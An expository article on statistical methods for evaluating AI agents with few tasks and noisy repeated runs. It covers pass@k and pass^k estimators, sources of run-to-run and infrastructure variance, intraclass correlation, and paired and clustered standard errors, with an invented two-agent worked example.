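# Statistical Methods for Small, Noisy Evaluations of AI Agents

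## Agentic evaluations and the claims drawn from them

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI system carries out a task over many steps, using tools, instead of answering a single question. For example, the system might receive a software project and a bug report. It reads files, edits code and runs commands until it stops, and an automatic check then runs the project's tests to see whether the bug is gone. Other evaluations involve rebooking a flight for a simulated customer, finding facts on live websites or reproducing the results of a scientific paper. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, and most readers want it so they can tell whether one system did better than another.

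A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and turns its output into actions. The model and scaffold together make an agent, and the score measures the combination, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also notes. A task is one problem in the evaluation, and a run (also called a "trial" or "rollout") is one attempt by one agent at one task. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, because models generate text partly at random and one different step early on can change the steps that follow.

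### Why there are few tasks and few runs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, shows the typical size of agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many groups share. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine models on nine benchmarks, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists how many tasks each benchmark contributes. AssistantBench, a set of web errands, has 33 tasks, and CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research, has 45. SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software bugs, and the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, have 50 each. The largest of the nine, a set of competitive programming problems, has 307.

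Cost is one reason for the small numbers. The first version of the leaderboard took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. Running one agent once on the 50 bugs in SWE-bench Verified Mini costs between $4 and $1,600, depending on the model and scaffold, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one 300-task web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They could afford only one run per task for most combinations of agent and benchmark, and they say cost prevented them from estimating uncertainty. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs per task would have raised the leaderboard's total cost to roughly $320,000. By April 2026 the leaderboard had stopped adding new models so that its maintainers could work on reliability.

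Expert labor is the other reason. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed *τ-bench* so that every customer request would have exactly one correct outcome in the company's database, which a program could check. They wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent on it, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity and repeated the process. For the retail part, they then ran each task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. This produced 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they say they chose quality over quantity. Comparisons with people take even more expert labor. RE-Bench, a research-engineering benchmark from the evaluation organization METR, has seven environments, and its human baseline took 71 attempts by experts.

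A small task set can be enough early in an agent's development. Anthropic recommends that developers begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to see in a small sample. It also says that mature agents may need larger and harder sets, since the differences of interest are smaller by then.

### The data, and an example

The results of an agentic evaluation form a table with three dimensions: agents, tasks and runs. Each cell holds a 1 if the run succeeded and a 0 if it failed. Some benchmarks give partial credit, but scoring only success or failure is more common. With only one run per task, the table doesn't show whether an agent failed by chance or because it can't do the task.

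The following example is invented. Two agents, A and B, attempt the same ten tasks, five times each, which makes 100 runs in all. Adding up the successes over the five runs gives this:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 of 50 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21 of 50 |
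| A minus B | 0 | 0 | +2 | +4 | 0 | +3 | +3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Agent A succeeds in 62% of its runs and agent B in 42%, a difference of 20 percentage points that would look like a clear win on a leaderboard. A is ahead on four of the ten tasks, B is ahead on task 8, and they are level on the other five, so the whole difference comes from five tasks. Is A the better agent, or could a second evaluation put B ahead?

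### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

An agent's pass@1 is its probability of solving a task in a single run, averaged over the tasks. The plain success rate estimates pass@1 at 62% for A and 42% for B.

Two other scores describe performance over several attempts. An agent's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks. It suits work such as programming, where tests can identify a successful attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs succeed. They intended it for work such as customer service, where every customer expects the right result. Their GPT-4o agent solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

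If an agent has made n runs on a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = \operatorname{mean}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \operatorname{mean}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

where the mean is over tasks and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Agent B solved task 3 in three of five runs, for instance. Five runs make ten possible pairs. In three of those pairs both runs succeeded and in one pair both failed, so for this task pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9.

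*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, gives answers that are too low on average. Agent B solved task 4 once in five runs, so this formula gives a pass@2 of 0.36, but four of the ten possible pairs of runs contain the success, so the correct estimate is 0.40. Raising the average success rate over all tasks to a power is a worse error. Agent A's 62% raised to the fifth power is about 9%, yet A solved four of the ten tasks in all five runs, so its estimated pass^5 is 40%. This calculation is valid only for a single task or for tasks of equal difficulty.

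| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 62% | 70% | 40% |
| Agent B | 42% | 70% | 20% |

The choice of score can therefore remove the difference between the agents' results. Over five attempts, each agent solves seven of the ten tasks at least once, though not the same seven. Someone who can try five times and keep the best result has no reason, on these results, to prefer A.

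### Words for uncertainty

If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, Agent A would score 62% one time and perhaps 56% or 66% at others. The standard error is the standard deviation of those scores, or the typical distance between a score and their average. In practice evaluators run only one evaluation, so they have to estimate the standard error from the spread of results within that one.

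A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a procedure designed to capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. That percentage describes the procedure over many repetitions, not the chance that the true value lies in one particular interval. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value, and it can fall below 95% when there are few tasks.

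A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one under some assumption, normally that the two agents are equally good. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that the agents are equal, the p-value is not the probability that they are, though people often read it that way.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. In an evaluation with low power, a real improvement often fails to reach significance, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that two agents are equally good.

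Bayesian methods instead start with a prior, a probability distribution that the analyst assigns to the unknown quantity before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior, the updated distribution. From the posterior, the analyst can calculate a credible interval, a range that holds, say, 95% of the probability. The analyst can also calculate the probability that A is better than B, which is what most people wanted from the p-value. The results depend on the prior, especially when data are scarce.

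### Earlier work on the problem

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, often on video games, had the same difficulty years earlier. A run in this field means training the software from scratch. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that researchers typically made 3 to 10 runs per game because more would have cost too much, and then published a single average or median without a measure of uncertainty.

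Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a research group with a smaller budget might have reported. The median scores varied so much that some published figures were far too high and others far too low, and for one pair of algorithms the published order was probably wrong. Estimating the median precisely took roughly 50 to 100 runs. They advised researchers to report intervals and avoid significance tests, because readers take "not significant" to mean "no difference", and because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant.

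*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) made a similar argument about language models. Developers commonly printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead exceeded the noise. Miller proposed treating an evaluation as an experiment and using the standard tools of experimental science, including standard errors, question-by-question comparisons and power calculations done in advance. The formulas rely on a large number of questions. Some question-and-answer tests have thousands, but the formulas are harder to apply to an agentic evaluation with 33 or 50 tasks. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey of the methods, finds that evaluators adopt the available tools unevenly.

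### Three claims from one difference

Before choosing a method, an evaluator has to define the target quantity (the "estimand"), which is exactly what the score is meant to estimate. "A is better than B" can mean at least three things, and the same 20 points may be good evidence for one of them but no evidence for another.

The narrowest claim is that A beats B on these ten tasks. The tasks are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the runs, and enough runs would settle the question. This is the right claim when the tasks themselves are what matters, as in a regression suite, a set of problems that developers rerun after each change to check that the agent can still do what it did before.

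People usually want to make a broader claim, that A beats B on tasks like these. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, observes that we almost never care about the particular items in a benchmark and report the number because we expect it to generalize. For the broader claim, the choice of tasks is a second source of uncertainty, which extra runs on the same ten tasks cannot remove. In the example, A's lead would be 13 points without task 4 and 27 points without task 8.

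*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Its intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

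People can disagree about which tasks count as "tasks like these". Miller assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen population. Real task sets are rarely random samples, and no formula for the standard error corrects for this. If a team collects its tasks from an agent's past failures, the results can support a claim about problems of that kind, but hardly one about users' ordinary requests.

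The broadest claim is that A's model is better than B's, whatever the scaffold. This claim calls for caution because the scaffold that works best can differ between models. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on a benchmark of web tasks, Anthropic's Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. An evaluator who had tried only one of the two would have favored one company's models without knowing it. Hardy and colleagues treat ranking complete agents and ranking their underlying models as separate problems, and find the model ranking much less reliable. The computing resources available to the agent can also matter. In internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources.

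Agents A and B each use only one scaffold, so their 100 runs provide no evidence about how either model would perform in a different one. The 20-point difference can support only the two narrower claims, and a calculation is needed to determine whether ten tasks with five runs each are enough to support either.

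## How much scores differ between identical runs

That calculation needs an estimate of how much an agent's score varies when neither the agent nor the tasks change. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues reported in open-source software. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token. Each of the twelve configurations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation of the ten scores, both in percentage points.

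| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

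The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation, which had a median of 1.5 points, is the better figure to apply to other evaluations. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, or 2.1 points. If two teams each ran the same agent once, their scores would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be this kind of noise, and estimate that detecting a real 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent.

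Those figures are for 500 tasks. Scores vary more between runs when there are fewer tasks, because chance successes and failures cancel out less in the average. On 50 tasks of the same kind, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become about 4.7.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the noise. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six comparisons and rose in four, although ten scores give only a rough estimate of it. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other. A developer who chooses temperature 0 to make results reproducible may therefore measure a worse agent without reducing the noise.

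Repeated runs also measure how much an agent gains from retries and how often it succeeds every time. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in any configuration was 24.9 points. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks on which five runs would include both successes and failures. It was 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2.

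### How identical runs come apart

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The servers that run language models split this arithmetic across many processors and handle several requests together, so the order can change with the hardware and the mix of requests. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, even at temperature 0. The model then continues from a different text, which changes the probabilities of all later tokens. At higher temperatures, the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs can differ even without rounding differences.

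Bjarnason and colleagues recorded the first token at which two runs on the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were the 9th and 32nd tokens, respectively. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

The paper describes one pair of runs in which the task was to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites, so that programmers could loop over the pages of a long list. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, generated the same 93 tokens of reasoning in both runs. The first run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, whose location it had assumed. It later put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the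 program, and the run failed. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of the code, found the right place and succeeded.

A trivial difference decided the outcome in this case, but that isn't typical. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, yet most tasks end the same way every time because the different routes lead to the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce more noise, since an early difference has more steps to spread through, but they did not test this.

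### Unstable tasks

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p. The result of one run, a 1 or a 0, then has a variance of p(1 − p). This is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.25 if it succeeds half the time. When the results on different tasks are independent, the score from one run on each of N tasks has the standard deviation

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

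A task with a 50% success rate therefore contributes nearly three times as much variance as one with a 90% success rate. If all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were at 50%, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points, not far above the 1.8 of the noisiest configuration. In the invented example, all the visible run-to-run noise comes from the tasks on which an agent had mixed results, which were tasks 5, 6 and 7 for Agent A and tasks 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 for Agent B.

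The number of unstable tasks varies widely. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tested a coding assistant on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and an irritable simulated user, which gave 32 test points. They chose GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, because its results were likely to vary, and ran it five times. It passed the automatic checks every time on 15 points, never on one, and sometimes on the other 16. With these counts, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for the pass rate. The benchmark's overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because it averages the pass rate with five scores from an AI judge.

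The total score can also stay the same between runs while the outcomes of individual tasks change. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate the parts of a user interface, reports two runs of GPT-5 mini on 278 tasks. The agent scored 52.5% in both, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

Newer models can still give different results in identical runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five runs of each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Depending on the agent, between 27% and 42% of the tasks had both successes and failures. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 43 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of those at least once in the other four. But *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports very steady results for GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in desktop software.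 It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Evaluators can't safely assume that a noise estimate from one benchmark or agent applies to another.

A noise estimate can change even when the same agent is tested again. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 professional tasks, and the grade (pass, partial credit or fail) varied between runs on 25% of the tasks. They then ran a random 50 of the 87 tasks five more times under the same configuration, and the grade varied on 46%.

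Yang, Yang and Liu (*WatchPoint*, 2026) compared two series of runs by the same model at temperature 0 on a benchmark of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. In one series, the agent could receive extra feedback after a failed first attempt. On first attempts alone, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) had different outcomes in the two series. A similar comparison with a second model gave 12.7%. In their logs, they found web servers that started late, commands that hit a 60-second limit and file listings that came back in a different order.

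Yang and colleagues attribute all these changes to noise, which probably overstates the noise. The benchmark software skips the rest of a project once a task has failed twice, so feedback that helps the agent pass one task also lets it attempt the next. But the 11.5% figure also understates how inconsistent the agent was, because most tasks failed in both series. Of the tasks that passed at least once, roughly half passed in only one series.

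Under the rule about dropping projects, one early failure can also eliminate many later tasks. In one project without extra feedback in either series, the agent solved 50% of the tasks within two attempts the first time and none the second time. The formula above assumes independent tasks, so it would understate the noise in a benchmark like this.

Whether noise changes a ranking depends on how far apart the agents' scores are. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, eight agents ran each task three times. Each agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the agents' averages ranged from 12% to 36%, and the same agents came first, second and last in every round.

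Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied six agents that were much closer in performance. The agents, built from three scaffolds and two models, each worked 52 times on the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from runs of the same agent typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst agents differed by only 0.0095. In comparisons of two scaffolds on the same model, based on the average of three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

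### Machines, websites and simulated users

An agent's environment adds its own random noise to scores and can also shift every score in the same direction. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove the shift, which is present in every run under the same setup. More runs only give a more precise estimate of the shifted score.

Both appear in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the source of the 6-point gap between the least and most generous resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark lists recommended memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system at first treated these amounts as hard limits and stopped any run that exceeded them, even briefly. Anthropic then tested the same Claude model under six settings, from these strict limits to no limits.

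Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommendation, the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised success by almost 4 points, although errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent try approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each.

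Running two agents on identical machines doesn't fully solve this. In one statistics task, some models start by installing the usual data-analysis packages and, under the strict memory limit, run out of memory before writing any solution code. Others code the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. Which kind of agent has the advantage therefore depends on the limit, so evaluators should report the limits along with the score.

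Time limits work in a similar way. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0, and they now allow eight hours for every task. Timeouts and errors became rarer. They also require a new major version and new runs whenever an agent's resources change, which keeps people from comparing scores from before and after the change.

Some influences can be either noise or a shift, depending on how the evaluator schedules the runs. Anthropic noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, though Anthropic has not measured the effect. This variation is random noise if the runs are spread over several days, but it becomes part of the difference between two agents if one runs at night and the other in the afternoon. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the provider of a hosted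 model can change the software behind the model's name at any time, which creates a similar risk. Evaluators can protect a comparison by alternating the agents' runs.

Infrastructure trouble can also change the task set. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, it limited OpenAI's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems.

Tasks that depend on the internet can change after they are written. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team found nine such tasks among the 89 in version 2.0, and another eight whose resources were too small for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. The team corrected 28 tasks in all for version 2.1, and the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, improved by 12.1%. Repeating the old version would not have exposed the problem, because a missing file is missing in every run. Live websites can also change, so *SaaS-Bench*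 (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs its own copies of 23 web applications, fixes the software versions and restores the original data before each run.

When a second model plays the user, its wording varies from run to run, which adds random noise to the scores. The choice of model also shifts the scores. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that success on the retail tasks of τ-bench varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. A hundred runs with one simulated customer would therefore give a very precise estimate of how well an agent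 serves that customer, but the agent may serve people better or worse.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose summarizing stability in one number, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Psychologists and medical researchers have long used it to check whether repeated measurements agree. It is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2},$$

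where σ_b² is the variance of the success rates between tasks and σ_w² is the average variance between runs on the same task, that is, the average of p(1 − p). An ICC of 1 means that each task always succeeds or always fails. An ICC of 0 means that every task has the same success rate, so only chance separates the results on one task from those on another.

They ran each question 64 times on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, with three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.56 on the first level, 0.66 on the second and 0.30 on the third. GPT-5 with web search had ICCs of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63. An ICC as high as 0.77 means most questions have success rates near 0 or 1. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a system can combine facts from several documents, eight models and search setups had ICCs from 0.50 to 0.74. Sediqin and colleagues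 obtained 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their 87 professional tasks.

The method Mustahsan and colleagues use gives values that are too high when there are few runs, because it calculates σ_b² from observed success rates, which still contain some noise from the runs. This noise adds σ_w²/T to σ_b², where T is the number of runs per task, and an analyst can subtract it. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the method's estimate was 0.43 after two runs per question and 0.30 after 64.

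In the invented example, Agent A's observed success rates have a variance of 0.200 between tasks, and the variance between runs is 0.070. Subtracting 0.070/5 leaves 0.186 for the tasks, so the ICC is 0.186/(0.186 + 0.070) = 0.73. The same steps give an ICC of 0.54 for Agent B. Without this subtraction, the ICCs would have been 0.74 and 0.58.

The ICC is less suitable for grading an agent. Mustahsan and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. But the ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time has an ICC of 0, while one that always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest has an ICC of 1. Under the proposed rule, replacing the second agent with the first would not count as a trustworthy gain, even though accuracy would rise from 50% to 95%.

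Their own FRAMES results show the same effect. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 77%, and the lowest ICC. Compared with GPT-4o with web search, its results varied more between runs, but the larger change was between questions, where its success rates varied only about half as much.

The ICC is more useful to an evaluator for showing where uncertainty comes from. When it is high, more runs on the same tasks add little information, and a claim about similar tasks depends mostly on which tasks happened to be in the set.

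## Standard errors: separating variation between tasks from variation between runs

For a claim about tasks in general, the standard error has to combine run-to-run noise with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### The variance of a score

The calculation uses Miller's assumption that tasks are drawn at random from a large, unseen population. An evaluator draws N tasks and runs an agent T times on each. Task i has a true success probability p_i. The observed success rate on that task equals p_i plus a random error with variance p_i(1 − p_i)/T. The score s̄ is the average of the N observed rates.

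The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of the score into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar s\mid\text{tasks}]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\bar s\mid\text{tasks})\big].$$

E[s̄ | tasks] is the average of the p_i, which is the score the agent would reach on a given set of tasks after infinitely many runs. The p_i are N independent draws, so the task part of the variance is σ_b²/N, where σ_b² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks.

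For the run part, hold the tasks fixed. The variance of s̄ is then the sum of the terms p_i(1 − p_i)/T, divided by N². On average over possible sets of tasks, each p_i(1 − p_i) equals σ_w², the average variance within a task, so N such terms give σ_w²/(NT). Together,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NT}.$$

Adding runs per task increases T, which reduces only the run part of the variance, while adding tasks reduces both parts. For Agent A in the invented example, σ_b² is 0.186 and σ_w² is 0.070, so with ten tasks and five runs per task the variance is 0.0186 + 0.0014 = 0.0200 and the standard error is 0.141. A million runs on each of the ten tasks would lower the standard error only to 0.136. The evaluator would then know A's success rate on these tasks almost exactly, but would be nearly as uncertain as before about how A does on other tasks.

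Variation between tasks contributes to the standard error even when an agent has no randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that correctly answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers. Repeating the test would always show a two-question lead. On a new set of 100 questions, however, each model's total would typically change by about five, so the lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

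An evaluator can calculate the standard error without estimating the two kinds of variation separately. The standard deviation of the observed success rates on the N tasks already reflects both, so dividing it by √N gives the standard error. Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, calculates it this way when the user asks for several runs per task.

### Counting runs as if they were tasks

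Two runs on the same task have the same success probability, so if one succeeds, the other is more likely to succeed too. A common mistake is to ignore this and treat A's 50 runs as 50 independent observations.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show what this leaves out by adding up covariances, which measure how far two results vary together. Each of the NT runs has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w². Each pair of different runs on one task also has a covariance of σ_b². Counting both orders of each pair, there are NT(T − 1) such covariances, and the pooled formula sets them all to zero. Adding them back gives the two-part formula above. The true variance is therefore larger than the pooled one by the factor

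$$1+(T-1)\times\text{ICC},$$

which survey statisticians call the design effect. With A's intraclass correlation of 0.73 and five runs per task, the factor is 3.9, so pooling makes the standard error about half as large as it should be. The understatement gets worse as runs are added.

Milletarì and Kundu also simulated an agent on 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After 20 runs per task, the score was 48%. From the same 400 results, the correct method gave a standard error of 0.073 and pooling gave 0.025. When they increased the runs per task to 100, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, but the correct one stayed high because there were still only 20 tasks.

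### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt separate sets of tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the variances of the two scores. One agent might have received easier tasks, so the standard error has to account for that. When both attempt the same tasks, an easy set helps both, and much of this uncertainty cancels.

A paired comparison takes advantage of this. The evaluator averages each agent's runs on each task, subtracts one average from the other to get a difference d_i, and applies the ordinary formula to the N differences, whose mean is d̄:

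$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

The order of the runs doesn't matter, since A's first run is no more related to B's first run than to B's fourth. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) uses this procedure. It averages three runs per task, then compares setups on 93 or 100 tasks, because it treats the task rather than the run as the unit of inference.

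Miller also writes the paired standard error in terms of the separate ones:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2=\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B,$$

where r is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks. If the separate standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction r. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts r between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests, because such models tend to find the same questions hard. In the invented example it is 0.61. A negative r is possible if one agent is good at exactly the tasks the other fails. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one to use.

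The variance of a paired difference splits in the same way as the variance of a score:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_D^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2+\sigma_{w,B}^2}{NT}.$$

Here σ_D² is the variance between tasks of A's true advantage over B. Difficulty that affects both agents equally does not add to it. Pairing does not change the run part, because the agents' runs succeed or fail independently given the task.

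For this reason, pairing and repeated runs work well together. Wang compared two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Without pairing, the difference was indistinguishable from noise. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors, and with pairing and averaging over five successive training checkpoints, it was 3.5. Nearly the same tasks were hard for both versions, so with one attempt per task, the task part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the run part. Wang found that the run part is usually larger in paired comparisons with one attempt per question. But this finding comes from tests of whether answers were correct, mostly with closely matched models, and agents built on different scaffolds may differ more from task to task.

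Published reports often omit the task-by-task results that a paired calculation needs. For those cases, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one attempt per question, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N). On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the difference between two agents scoring around 60% would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a 5-point lead would be weak evidence that one agent is better.

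### Tasks that come in families

Pairing accounts for difficulty that the agents share, but the formula still assumes that the tasks are independent. Tasks that use the same codebase, website or document may not be. An agent that can't work out how to install a project will fail every bug-fixing task in it, so ten bugs from that project provide less information than ten from different projects.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. For n observations s_{i,c} in clusters c, it adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the usual variance:

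$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

If results within a cluster tend to be on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. For two agents on the same tasks, the paired and clustered version is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j(d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)},$$

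in which the sums include i = j.

The adjustment can be large. In Miller's analysis of Anthropic models, it multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Repeated runs of the same task also form a cluster. Applying the clustered formula to A's 50 runs gives a standard error of 0.134, close to the 0.141 from averaging by task first. The clustered result is slightly smaller because the formula lacks the correction that comes from dividing by N − 1 instead of N. With ten tasks, averaging first is safer.

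Task families can also affect the standard error in the example. Suppose the ten tasks came in pairs from five codebases: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 6 and 7, and 9 and 10. A would be ahead in two codebases, behind in one and level in two. The standard error is 0.167 when calculated from the five codebase averages, compared with 0.119 when the ten tasks are treated as independent. Milletarì and Kundu also group tasks this way, into what they call scenarios, and apply the same split again with scenarios as the units to average.

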